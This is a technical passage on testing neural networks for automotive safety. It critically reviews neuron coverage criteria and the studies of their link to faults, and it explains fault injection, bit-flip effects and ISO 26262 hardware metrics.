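Pei and colleagues argue that each neuron tends to pick out its own feature of the input, so inactive neurons point to learned rules that the tests have not used. They have some evidence for this, because activation is clearly related to what an image shows. In a digit-reading network with 268 neurons, an image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, compared with 46 for two images of different digits.

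But Pei and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot always match a neuron to a particular object or property. This matters for the second purpose of coverage in ISO 26262. An engineer can read a branch that has never run and decide whether it belongs in the program, but nobody can tell from the weights of a neuron that has never been active whether the network ought to contain it.

The percentage also depends heavily on the threshold. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) measured the neuron coverage of ResNet20, a network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, on its standard 10,000 test images. Coverage was 100% at a threshold of 0, 99.16% at 0.5 and 13.99% at 0.75. A requirement for "90% neuron coverage" therefore means little unless it specifies the threshold and any rescaling.

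It should also define what counts as a neuron. Many image networks have convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position in the image. Pei and colleagues list 14,888 neurons for the image classifier VGG-16, which matches a count of one neuron per filter. Counting every position separately gives millions.

### Criteria with ranges and rankings

With a threshold of 0, neuron coverage counts a neuron as covered whether it outputs 0.1 or 50. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues proposed finer criteria in *DeepGauge* (2018). Three of them require the tester to profile the network by running the training data through it and recording each neuron's lowest and highest outputs, lowₙ and highₙ.

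**k-multisection coverage** divides each neuron's range into *k* equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach:

KMNC(*T*) = Σₙ |{sections of *n* that some *x* in *T* reaches}| ÷ (*k* · |*N*|)

**Boundary coverage** counts the regions outside the range, two for each neuron:

NBC(*T*) = (|{*n* : out(*n*, *x*) > highₙ for some *x*}| + |{*n* : out(*n*, *x*) < lowₙ for some *x*}|) ÷ (2 · |*N*|)

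**Strong-activation coverage** uses only the upper region:

SNAC(*T*) = |{*n* : out(*n*, *x*) > highₙ for some *x*}| ÷ |*N*|

**Top-k coverage** needs no profile. It counts the neurons that have been among the *k* most active in their layer for at least one test:

TKNC(*T*) = |{*n* : *n* is among the top *k* of its layer for some *x*}| ÷ |*N*|

If a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 10 on the training data and *k* = 5, each section is 2 wide. Four tests with outputs of 1, 3, 3.5 and 12 reach two of the five sections, so the neuron's multisection coverage is 40%. The output of 12 lies above the range and covers the upper region. If this is a ReLU neuron, no test can cover the lower region, because its output cannot fall below 0. In a network made up of such neurons, boundary coverage cannot exceed 50%.

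One input gives each neuron one output, so it can reach at most one section per neuron. *DeepGini* (2019) points out that almost all tests therefore have the same multisection coverage when measured individually, so the criterion cannot rank individual images. With *k* = 1,000, a tester needs at least 1,000 inputs for full coverage. Usman and colleagues found that multisection coverage of ResNet20 fell from 98.75% to 71.16% when they raised *k* from 10 to 1,000. Boundary coverage was below 6% on all five of their networks. They attribute this to test images that closely resemble the training images.

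The same name can also refer to different formulas. Suppose a network has 100 neurons, and the tests push ten of them above their range and four others below it. By the formula above, boundary coverage is 14/200, or 7%. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) divides by the number of neurons instead, which gives 14%. Sun and colleagues count only the upper region, which gives 10/100, or 10%. Their multisection coverage is also stricter, because it counts a neuron only once the tests have reached all its sections. Researchers still use the criteria despite these differences. *Fuzzing the brain* (2025), for example, applied all five to machine-learning models that control electrical stimulation of the nervous system.

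### A criterion modelled on MC/DC

All the criteria so far look at neurons one at a time. Sun and colleagues wanted to test how neurons affect each other, as MC/DC does for conditions and decisions. In their scheme, a neuron in one layer plays the part of the decision, and the neurons in the layer before it are the conditions. A neuron's sign is positive if its sum *u* is zero or more, and negative otherwise. Two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ give **sign-sign coverage** of the pair (*i*, *j*), with *i* in one layer and *j* in the next, if

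- the sign of *i* differs between *x*₁ and *x*₂,
- every other neuron in the layer of *i* keeps its sign, and
- the sign of *j* differs between *x*₁ and *x*₂.

Coverage is the fraction of all pairs that the test set covers. Sun and colleagues prove that a test set with full sign-sign coverage also has full neuron coverage at a threshold of 0. Three variants replace one or both sign changes with a large enough change in value, and the developer decides how large it must be. Sun and colleagues used a ratio of 2 in one variant and 5 in another, and call these choices empirical.

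The resemblance to MC/DC is weaker than the definition suggests, because a neuron can keep its sign while its value changes a great deal, whereas a program condition that stays true has not changed. Sun and colleagues' own example shows this. Three neurons *a*, *b* and *c* feed a neuron *d* with weights 2, −7 and 1. For the first input, *a* outputs 0.4 and the other two output 0, so the sum in *d* is 0.8. For the second, *a* drops to 0, *b* rises from 0 to 2 and *c* stays at 0, so the sum is −14. The pair (*a*, *d*) counts as covered because *d* has changed sign and *a* is the only neuron in its layer that has. Yet the whole −14 comes from *b*. Had *b* stayed at 0, the sum in *d* would have been 0, which counts as positive, so *d* would not have changed sign.

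The number of pairs grows with the product of neighbouring layer sizes. One of Sun and colleagues' small digit networks has 378 hidden neurons and 22,852 pairs between its hidden layers. They searched for test inputs with linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, and each call took between half a second and one second. At one call per pair, that network would need three to six hours. VGG-16 has two neighbouring layers of 4,096 neurons each, which form 16.8 million pairs and would need about three months even at half a second per pair. For VGG-16, Sun and colleagues therefore switched to a faster search without guarantees, used groups of neurons as conditions and sampled 2,000 pairs at random. On the small networks, they also tried keeping only each neuron's ten strongest incoming connections, which gave similar results. Doing the same for the two VGG-16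 layers would cut the 16.8 million pairs to about 41,000.

| Criterion | What the tester has to set | Cost on a large network |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Threshold *t* | One run per test |
| k-multisection | *k*, and ranges from training data | A run over the training data, then at least *k* tests |
| Boundary | Ranges from training data | The same profiling run, then a search for inputs outside the ranges |
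| Strong-activation | Ranges from training data | As for boundary coverage, for the upper end only |
| Top-k | *k* | One run per test, plus a ranking of every layer |
| Sign-sign | The zero point, and any grouping of neurons | Pairs of tests for up to millions of neuron pairs |

### Full coverage with a wrong answer

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show what full coverage can miss. It takes two numbers and computes

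*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), output = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The output is the distance between the two numbers. Suppose the requirement was to cap that distance at 5.

| Input | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (9, 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 | 5 |

The first two inputs activate every neuron and produce correct outputs, so neuron coverage at a threshold of 0 is 100% and every test passes. The third input reveals the fault, but a tester going by the coverage figure would have no reason to try it.

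The finer criteria do not necessarily help. If both hidden neurons ranged from 0 to 4 on the training data, the inputs (4.5, 0) and (0, 4.5) achieve full strong-activation coverage of these neurons, and the network correctly outputs 4.5 for both inputs. Sign-sign coverage of the neuron pairs that lead to the output stays at 0% with any test inputs, because the output is never negative and so cannot change sign.

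Program coverage has the same weakness. A programmer could write the function as "if *x*₁ > *x*₂, return *x*₁ − *x*₂, otherwise return *x*₂ − *x*₁" and forget the limit. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) would then give full statement coverage, branch coverage and MC/DC, because coverage tools measure only existing code and the faulty program has none for the limit. In conventional development, testers who know the requirement would try a distance of 5.1 and find the mistake, but they have no such requirement for most of what a pedestrian detector has to do.

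A test set with higher coverage might still tend to find more faults, which later studies have measured. But full neuron coverage is cheap to obtain. Pei and colleagues' tool, also called DeepXplore, takes an unlabelled image on which several networks agree and changes it in small steps to increase

Σₖ *F*ₖ(*x*) − λ₁ · *F*ⱼ(*x*) + λ₂ · *f*ₙ(*x*)

Here *F*(*x*) is the score a network gives to the class that all the networks first chose, *j* is one network picked at random, *k* runs over the others, and *f*ₙ is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet. The first two terms push network *j* to disagree with the rest, and the third pushes up neuron coverage. The tool detects mistakes by disagreement between networks instead of by labels, so it misses any mistake that all the networks share.

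Starting from 2,000 images per run, the tool found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each of the three driving networks. In one disagreement, a network steered left for a road image but right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker copy. With 12 starting images, the tool reached 100% neuron coverage of the driving networks in 9.8 to 12.3 seconds on a laptop, apparently with an activation threshold of 0. Pei and colleagues did not count the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate. In the driving networks, these are the last layers, and they turn the detected features into a steering angle.

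Pei and colleagues also ran the tool on handwritten digits with and without the neuron term to test its contribution. In the first of three runs, the term raised neuron coverage from 69.4% to 70.6% and reduced disagreements from 871 to 776. They considered this a worthwhile trade-off because the images became more diverse, which they measured by the average pixel difference from the starting image. In that experiment, however, the tool could only brighten or darken a whole image evenly, so a larger pixel difference meant a stronger change in brightness, which need not expose a different kind of mistake.

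## Whether neuron coverage measures the quality of a test set

A developer who reports 95% neuron coverage wants an assessor to conclude that the tests were thorough. The reasoning comes from code coverage and depends on four premises:

- Each neuron stands for a piece of behaviour that someone can trace to a requirement.
- The network treats inputs that activate the same neurons alike, so one of them can represent the rest.
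- A neuron that no test activates reveals a gap in the tests or a function that nobody intended.
- Test sets with higher coverage find more faults.

The premises about requirements, similar inputs and gaps are roughly true for program code, and they explain why coverage might help testers find faults there. For neural networks, coverage could in principle help even if all three premises were false. The link between coverage and faults therefore has to be tested experimentally, and researchers have run many such experiments since 2019.

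### What a neuron stands for

An engineer can find the sentence in the specification that corresponds to the branch comparing the time to collision with 1.2 seconds, but nobody writes requirements for single neurons. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, also doubt that activating a neuron resembles executing a statement. A test that executes a new statement usually exercises something new because a program's behaviour is largely discrete, whereas a network's behaviour is continuous and its meaning may lie in the pattern of all activations.

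Suppose a detector's last layer has two neurons, with activations *h*₁ and *h*₂, and the detector reports a person when *h*₁ − *h*₂ is above zero. It reports a person for an image that produces activations of 3 and 1, but not for one that produces 1 and 3. Both images activate both neurons at a threshold of 0, so running the second after the first adds no neuron coverage, even though the detector gives the opposite answer.

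Because *k*-multisection coverage divides each neuron's range into sections, it would separate these two images. But once the tests include both, an image with activations of 3 and 3 adds no coverage either, even though it is untested and lies on the border between "person" and "no person". Any criterion that measures neurons one at a time can miss untested combinations in this way.

### Similar activations, different answers

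Yan and colleagues tested directly whether networks treat inputs with similar coverage similarly. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that creates an adversarial example by calculating how each pixel affects the network's error and changing the image in small steps until the network gives a wrong answer. They modified the attack to limit how much the coverage could change. It still succeeded almost every time on all eight of their networks, which classify digits, house numbers and small photographs. An image can therefore add almost nothing to coverage and still expose a mistake.

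A finer criterion does not necessarily solve the problem. One variant records which *k* neurons are most active in each layer and counts the different patterns across the whole network. Yan and colleagues found that this count grew almost linearly with the number of images, and that ordinary and adversarial images raised it by almost the same amount. Because nearly every image produces a new pattern, the count measures little more than the size of the test set.

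Li and colleagues argued in 2019 that structural criteria may be too coarse for adversarial inputs and too fine for natural inputs that the network misclassifies. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) summarise this argument in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*

### What an inactive neuron reveals

If inactive neurons mark gaps in testing, tests that activate them should be more valuable than tests that don't. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) checked this in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, which replicated work by Yan and colleagues and extended it to four datasets and nine networks. They used DeepHunter, a tool that creates test images by altering existing ones, such as by rotating or blurring them, and uses coverage to guide the search. They separated the images that raised coverage from those that left it unchanged,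 then retrained networks on each group. The quality of the retrained networks did not differ significantly. The statistical test could have missed a small difference, but only a clear difference would justify the effort of meeting a coverage target.

Some neurons may also stay inactive because nothing a camera normally sees would activate them. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, studied what happens when testers activate them anyway. They extended two attack methods with a term that spreads activity more evenly across each layer, which usually raises neuron coverage. They varied the settings and the weight of this term across eight networks, two of which predict steering angles, and produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. They then calculated 64 correlations between neuron coverage and the realism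 of the images, measured with two standard scores for computer-generated pictures. In 44 cases, images became less realistic as coverage rose. Only one case showed a strong correlation between higher coverage and more realistic images.

Raising coverage can also skew what a test set contains. Each set began with every class equally represented, but some classes activate more neurons than others, and raising coverage pushed the network's answers towards those classes. Higher coverage went with less balanced answers in 21 of the 64 cases, and correlated strongly with more balanced answers in only three. For a pedestrian detector, a similar tool might produce too many crowded, high-contrast scenes, because they activate more neurons, and too few scenes with a single dark figure on an empty road.

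An inactive neuron has at least two possible explanations: the test set may lack a relevant kind of image, or the neuron may respond only to images the car will never encounter. Inspecting the weights does not show which is correct.

### Coverage and the number of faults

Early evidence that coverage finds faults was flawed because adding any images to a test set can raise coverage. Researchers had added adversarial images to an ordinary test set of equal size and found that coverage rose. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the flaw on ResNet-20, a classifier of small photographs. Five thousand ordinary images gave a *k*-multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary images raised it to 64.50%.

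Chen and colleagues therefore compared test sets of equal size. They used nine combinations of dataset and network, including the steering networks Dave and Chauffeur. For each network and each method of producing adversarial images, they assembled 500 sets of 1,000 images, each with a random share of adversarial images. They calculated the rank correlation between a set's coverage and that share. A correlation of 1 means that ranking the sets by coverage gives the same order as ranking them by adversarial share, and −1 means that the order is reversed.

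There were 29 combinations of network and attack. For *k*-multisection coverage, the correlation reached 0.4, the usual limit for "moderate", in only one of them and was negative in 13. Strong-activation coverage, which counts neurons pushed above their range on the training data, did best of the five structural criteria. It reached 0.4 in five combinations, and its correlation was negative in three. The steering networks show how unstable the results are:

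| Criterion | Dave, image partly covered | Dave, light changed | Chauffeur, image partly covered | Chauffeur, light changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 0.19 | −0.86 | 0.27 | −0.06 |
| *k*-multisection | −0.03 | −0.43 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| Strong-activation | 0.53 | −0.65 | 0.81 | 0.16 |

For Dave, strong-activation coverage tended to rise with the share of partly obscured images and fall with the share of images in altered light. A developer who chose the test set with higher coverage would therefore tend to get more difficult images in the first case and fewer in the second. Chen and colleagues tested Sun and colleagues' computationally demanding sign-sign criterion only in a small separate experiment.

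They also repeated the analysis on unaltered images, counting each image the network got wrong as a fault. This is closer to what a car maker needs to know. No criterion reached a correlation of 0.4 on any network, and about three quarters of the correlations were not statistically significant. However, this test was hard for any criterion to pass, because random sets of 1,000 images from the same collection contain nearly the same share of errors. Even for a network that is wrong on 32% of images, the standard deviation of the error rate between sets is only about 1.5 percentage points, which leaves little variation for coverage to predict. Li and colleagues also found no correlation on natural images, according to Pavlitskaya and colleagues.

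Harel-Canada and colleagues added a term to attacks to raise neuron coverage, then counted how many of the resulting images still misled the network. Of their 64 correlations between coverage and attack success, 33 were negative, 23 were positive and eight had no value. Only two were both strong and positive. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% without the added term to 35% at its highest weight.

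That drop shows that raising coverage involves a trade-off, but not that high coverage makes a test set worse. A search with two goals usually does worse on each than a search for that goal alone, whatever the second goal is. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe their result as a lack of correlation. They do not call neuron coverage useless, but they warn against making it the objective when generating tests.

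### Coverage and better networks

Yan and colleagues imitated how engineers repair a network by retraining it. In each of ten steps, they chose the 250 adversarial images that raised coverage the most, added them to the training data and retrained the network. They then used eleven measures to assess how well each version withstood attacks. Coverage rose throughout, but none of these measures improved steadily. Most correlations between the coverage criteria and the measures were between −0.4 and 0.4.

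Dong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019 with 100 image classifiers. According to Pavlitskaya and colleagues, Dong's team measured robustness in two ways that do not depend on a particular attack, and found that neither high coverage nor robustness guaranteed the other. Retraining that raised coverage did not reliably make a network more robust either.

These studies mostly used small images with one object each. Pavlitskaya and colleagues studied a task much closer to that of the pedestrian detector, as part of a German project on safeguarding AI perception for automated driving. They trained YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, to find people in the crowded scenes of the CrowdHuman dataset. They used 10,000 images for training, 5,000 for finding faults and another 4,370 for the final test.

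To find faults, they altered images and compared the detector's mean average precision before and after. This score rises when the detector finds people and falls when it draws false boxes. An altered image counted as a fault if the score fell to 60% or less of its original value, or to 30% or less in a stricter version. Some alterations were ordinary changes in brightness, contrast, sharpness, position and scale. Others came from an adversarial attack that makes the detector output many false boxes.

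Pavlitskaya and colleagues then retrained the detector on the faults. For most of the retrained versions, they accepted a fault only if the alteration also raised coverage, which they measured as neuron, boundary or strong-activation coverage, or the last two together. For the rest, they ignored coverage. The table shows the average improvement over the original detector, as a percentage of its performance:

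| Images used for retraining | Images used for the final test | Coverage required | Coverage ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alterations | Unaltered | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| Ordinary alterations | Corrupted | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Ordinary alterations | Adversarial | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| Adversarial | Unaltered | 26.4% | 27.2% |
| Adversarial | Corrupted | 35.9% | 36.4% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 63.5% | 67.2% |

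The corrupted images contain disturbances such as noise, blur or fog. In five of the six comparisons, the detectors did slightly better when the search for faults ignored coverage. Only two detectors for each type of alteration were retrained without the coverage condition, which is too few to show that coverage does harm. The two retrained on ordinary alterations improved by 58% and 69% on adversarial images, so a gap of three or four points between averages means little. But there is no sign of a benefit large enough to justify the extra work. The study had no detector retrained on randomly chosen extra images, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the faults and how much from having more data.

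The original detector's performance fell from 43.5% on the unaltered test images to 25.3% on the corrupted ones, while its neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25 fell only from 64.8% to 63.7%. A developer looking only at coverage would have considered the two test sets almost equivalent, and the harder one slightly worse.

### A criterion without thresholds

One response to these results is that the early criteria were simply too crude. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed neural coverage (NLC), which has no thresholds or sections to set. It measures how widely the activations in a layer spread and how they vary together. For a layer with *m* neurons,

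NLC(layer) = (1/*m*²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(*i*, *j*)|

where cov(*i*, *j*) is the covariance of neurons *i* and *j* over the test set, and the covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. The score for the network is the sum over its layers. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, NLC outperformed the older criteria.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC is not a coverage criterion, because its value can fall when a tester adds tests. Suppose two tests produce activations of +10 and −10 in a single neuron. The mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two tests that produce +5 and −5 reduces the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5, so the larger set gets a lower score.

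Yuan and colleagues had noticed this and proposed counting only tests that raise the score. The score then depends on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, it starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 when +10 and −10 follow. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the other two tests are ignored. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times to measure this effect. Across three networks, the lowest score was between 0.8% and 4.2% below the highest on small photographs. On ImageNet, a collection of larger and more varied photographs, the gap was between 7.5% and 10.4%.

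NLC also has no maximum, so developers have no target at which to stop. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, more than 89% of the total came from the last layer, which makes the sum over all layers misleading. They suggest reporting each layer separately and replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which reflects the volume that the activations fill. In their example, two layers with differently connected neurons have the same sum, 16, but determinants of 56 and 48. They acknowledge that the determinant would not solve the other problems.

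Kim and colleagues also dispute part of the evidence for NLC. Yuan and colleagues had decided in advance which test sets should get higher coverage, ranking, for example, 10,000 ordinary images above 1,000 adversarially altered images that the network still classified correctly. Kim and colleagues tested both kinds of image on 101 deliberately damaged versions of a network. The ordinary images exposed 44 of these versions and the altered images exposed 46. This difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it undermines the assumption that they are clearly worse.

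With threshold-based criteria, coverage never falls as tests are added, because a covered neuron stays covered, but the thresholds are arbitrary. NLC avoids arbitrary thresholds but lacks the properties that would let a developer use it as a target. Kim and colleagues think a continuous measure with those properties may be possible, for instance one based on volume, although it could take a lot of computation.

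### Surprise, paths and the space of inputs

Other researchers measure how unusual a test is instead of counting neurons. Surprise adequacy compares a test's activations in one layer with those of the training images. The likelihood-based version estimates a density *f* from the training activations and defines the surprise of an input *x* as −log *f*(*x*), so rare patterns score high. The distance-based version is the ratio *a*/*b*, where *a* is the distance from the test to the nearest training image of the class that the network chose, and *b* is the distance from that training image to the nearest one of another class. If *a* is 4 and *b* is 8, the surprise is 0.5. If *a* rises to 12, the surprise is 1.5, and the image does not much resemble the class that the network chose.

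**Surprise coverage** divides the range of surprise values into sections and counts how many the tests reach, so a good test set should include familiar, unusual and very unusual images. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the likelihood-based version correlated at least moderately with the share of adversarial images for five of the nine networks. On the steering networks, the correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.99, far better than those of the structural criteria.

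Two other results from the same study make this less encouraging. The tester has to choose the upper end of the range, which is meant to exclude irrelevant images. When Chen and colleagues lowered it to cut off the most surprising tenth of the values, the correlation for ResNet-20 under one attack changed from 0.71 to −0.86. For the two steering networks, the correlation with errors on unaltered images was only 0.07 and 0.01. Surprise coverage may therefore be good at detecting tampered images but poor at predicting ordinary mistakes, although the weakness on ordinary mistakes is uncertain because the random test sets varied little.

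**Neuron path coverage** tries to reconstruct the network's decision structure, so that testers can count paths through it as they would in a program. **Input distribution coverage** examines the test images instead of the inside of the tested network. Testers train a second network, a variational autoencoder, to summarise images by a small number of features, and then count which combinations of feature values the tests contain. With three features divided into four ranges each, there are three pairs of features and 16 combinations per pair, so testers have 48 combinations to cover.

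Kim and colleagues report that input distribution coverage correlates strongly with fault detection and complements criteria based on neurons. It also has the practical advantage that its combinations stay the same when a developer retrains the detector, whereas every neuron may change its role. But the autoencoder learns its features in training, so they may not correspond to anything an engineer would name, and it may ignore a detail that matters, such as a white cane. Developers can avoid this by counting combinations of named conditions such as rain and darkness, which is part of validation against the operational design domain.

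### What can be said for neuron coverage

The experiments are much stronger evidence against coverage as a measure of adequacy than against coverage as a search aid. A test generator needs a signal to guide it, and coverage can be useful for this even if its absolute value means nothing. Kim and colleagues accept this use of NLC, with the reservation that its value can fall.

Coverage-guided tools also find mistakes that other tools miss. In Yan and colleagues' comparison, PGD was usually the more effective attack, misleading the networks with 89% to 100% of its images, against 62% to 94% for DeepHunter. But training on PGD images did not reliably protect a network against DeepHunter's images, and training on coverage-guided images gave almost no protection against PGD. One network that reads house numbers still had an accuracy of 0% under PGD after coverage-guided retraining, compared with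 46.6% after training on PGD images. Yang and colleagues found the same mismatch even when they restricted DeepHunter to the kinds of pixel changes that PGD can make. A team will therefore probably find more mistakes by using both tools than by using either alone. It is less clear that coverage is the reason, because DeepHunter also searches differently from PGD. The person-detection study tested this more directly by comparing results with and without the coverage condition, and found no benefit.

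A stronger objection is that most of these studies count an adversarial example as a fault, while developers, as Kim and colleagues point out, use the word much more broadly, to include errors in the training code and badly chosen training settings. A test set of only adversarial images might find many faults and still leave most ordinary traffic untested, so it should not necessarily have high coverage. A weak correlation between coverage and adversarial examples is therefore only partial evidence against a coverage criterion. Kim and colleagues recommend testing the criteria on real faults, though no comprehensive collection of these exists yet, or on deliberately damaged networks. Until someone does this for pedestrian detectors, developers have no good reason to assume either that coverage predicts such faults or that it cannot.

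Researchers also disagree about code coverage. Yan and colleagues regard its link with software quality as well established, while Harel-Canada and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Inozemtseva and Holmes that found no correlation between coverage and defect detection. But code coverage, which ISO 26262 recommends, is useful even if the percentage doesn't predict defects, because an engineer can inspect an unexecuted branch and act on it. Neuron coverage has no such second use, so its value as safety evidence depends almost entirely on a link with faults that the experiments have so far failed to find.

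## Fault injection into neural networks

Neuron coverage concerns output insufficiencies, which are wrong answers from a network that runs exactly as built. A random hardware error can make even a very good network give wrong answers. Such errors are too rare to wait for, so testers use fault injection, in which they deliberately introduce a fault and observe whether the system tolerates it, detects it or passes on a wrong result.

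### Testing the safety mechanisms

Under ISO 26262, engineers use fault injection mainly to test safety mechanisms, the parts of a design that detect or handle faults. In software, a tester might overwrite the time to collision with a negative number and check that a plausibility test blocks the braking request. In hardware, a tester might flip a bit in memory and check that the error-correcting code (ECC) repairs it. ECC stores a few extra bits with each memory word. The common type corrects one wrong bit per word and detects two. The standard recommends fault injection for ASIL A and B and highly recommends it for C and D, according to the conference slides *Functional Safety Verification for ISO 26262*.

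**Diagnostic coverage** is the share of a hardware part's failure rate that its safety mechanisms detect or control. Engineers state failure rates in FIT (failures in time), where 1 FIT is one failure in a billion hours. They use diagnostic coverage to calculate the three hardware metrics that New Electronics' *Hardware progress* describes as crucial:

- The **single-point fault metric** is the share of the safety-related failure rate that cannot violate a safety goal directly, because the fault is harmless by itself or a mechanism catches it.
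- The **latent fault metric** concerns faults that stay unnoticed until another fault makes them dangerous. A broken ECC checker, for example, does no harm until a memory bit flips.
- The **probabilistic metric for random hardware failures** is the rate of dangerous failures that remains.

The slides give these targets:

| Metric | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
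| Latent fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Remaining dangerous failures | 100 FIT | 100 FIT | 10 FIT |

Suppose the safety-related parts of a chip have a combined failure rate of 400 FIT, and every failure that the safety mechanisms miss is dangerous. With 97% diagnostic coverage, 12 FIT remain, which is good enough for ASIL C but misses both the 99% and the 10 FIT targets for ASIL D. With 99% coverage, 4 FIT remain and the chip meets both.

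Grosse, Hampton and colleagues explain in *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms* that engineers start with a cautious estimate of diagnostic coverage for each part and refine it by detailed fault analysis where necessary. They also note that a fault inside a safety mechanism can violate a safety goal. For example, a faulty ECC circuit might "correct" a healthy bit.

### One flipped bit

The effect of a flipped bit depends on how the chip stores numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits that form a whole number *e*, and 23 mantissa bits that form a whole number *m*. Its value is normally

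(−1)ˢ · 2^(*e* − 127) · (1 + *m*/2²³)

For a weight of 0.5, *s* is 0, *e* is 126 (01111110 in binary) and *m* is 0. Flipping a single bit gives:

| Flipped bit | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit (*e* = 254) | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit (*e* = 62) | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit (*e* = 127) | 1 |
| Top mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.5 + about 6 × 10⁻⁸ |

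Only flipping the top exponent bit produces an absurd number, and the result also depends on the stored value. Flipping it turns 1.0 into infinity but 2.0 into 0, because that bit is already 1 in 2.0. Trained weights are usually well below 1, so the flip nearly always makes them enormous.

A bit flip does limited damage to a weight stored as an 8-bit whole number. In the quantisation example from an earlier section, the step size was 0.005, so a weight of 0.5 is stored as 100. Flipping the top bit changes 100 to −28, which represents −0.14. This change of 0.64 is the most that a single flip can change a weight, and it is about as large as the largest weight in that network. However, if the chip stores the step size as a floating-point number, a flip there can corrupt every weight that uses that step size.

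A smaller worst case does not guarantee a lower failure rate per fault. One in eight flips in an 8-bit number hits the top bit, compared with one in 32 in a 32-bit number, where most of the other flips are harmless. But 8-bit weights take up a quarter of the memory that 32-bit weights do, so fewer particles hit them.

### Running a campaign

Testers can inject faults into a real chip with a particle beam, into a detailed simulation of its circuits, or into the software that runs the network. Beams are realistic but expensive, and circuit simulation is too slow for large numbers of faults in a big network. Most campaigns therefore use software. One widely used tool is PyTorchFI, which alters weights and neuron outputs in networks built with PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. Gräfe, Sha and colleagues (2023), in *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models*, extended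 it into PyTorchALFI, which manages whole campaigns. A campaign has four steps:

1. **Choose the fault model.** A transient fault flips a bit once, while a permanent fault keeps it stuck at 0 or 1. A flipped weight affects every image until the memory reloads. A flipped activation, the output of one neuron, affects only the image the network is processing.
2. **Sample the locations.** Each fault needs a layer, a position in it and a bit. PyTorchALFI can choose layers in proportion to their size, since a layer with ten times as many weights is ten times as likely to be hit.
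3. **Run each image with and without the fault.** With 1,000 images, five passes and one fault per image, the tool prepares 5,000 faults. It saves them in a file, so that engineers can inject exactly the same faults again after adding a safety mechanism.
4. **Classify the result.** A fault is masked if the output stays the same. It is detected if something raises an error, for example because a value has become infinite. If the output changes without any error signal, the result is silent data corruption.

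The tester has to define how large a change in the output must be to count. A classifier's output has changed if its top answer is different, but a detector returns boxes with scores. For the pedestrian detector, a drop from 0.9 to 0.8 makes no difference to the braking logic, whereas a drop from 0.52 to 0.48 takes the score below the detection threshold, and the person is missed. A sensible definition would count lost detections of people and new false boxes.

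Reported rates depend heavily on these choices. Gräfe and colleagues report a silent corruption rate of 11.8% for the image classifier VGG-16 with one weight fault per image, flipping only exponent bits. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) reports 2.4% for the same type of network with flips spread over all 32 bits. For the object detector RetinaNet, Gräfe and colleagues report that one weight fault per image produced incorrect detections in 4.2% of cases.

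### Silent corruption on accelerators

Researchers long assumed that neural networks tolerate hardware faults well because they tolerate small disturbances. Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, using four image classifiers on simulated accelerators, chips that multiply and add in many parallel units. In each run, they injected one random fault into a latch, a small storage cell between the arithmetic circuits, for a total of 3,000 faults per latch type.

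The number format strongly affected how often a fault changed the network's top answer. In AlexNet, 0.38% of faults did so with 32-bit floating-point numbers, and 7.19% did with a 32-bit fixed-point format that reserved 21 bits for the whole-number part. The rate was up to 240 times lower with a fixed-point format that reserved only five bits for that part. With more whole-number bits, a flipped bit can produce numbers far larger than any the network needs. Li and colleagues therefore advise designers to choose a format with just enough range.

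They also found that, on average, 84% of faults in AlexNet vanished before the last layer. Either a ReLU replaced the faulty value with zero, or a pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in a small area, discarded it.

To compare the results with a hardware target, Li and colleagues calculated

FIT = Σ (raw fault rate per megabit · size in megabits · silent corruption probability)

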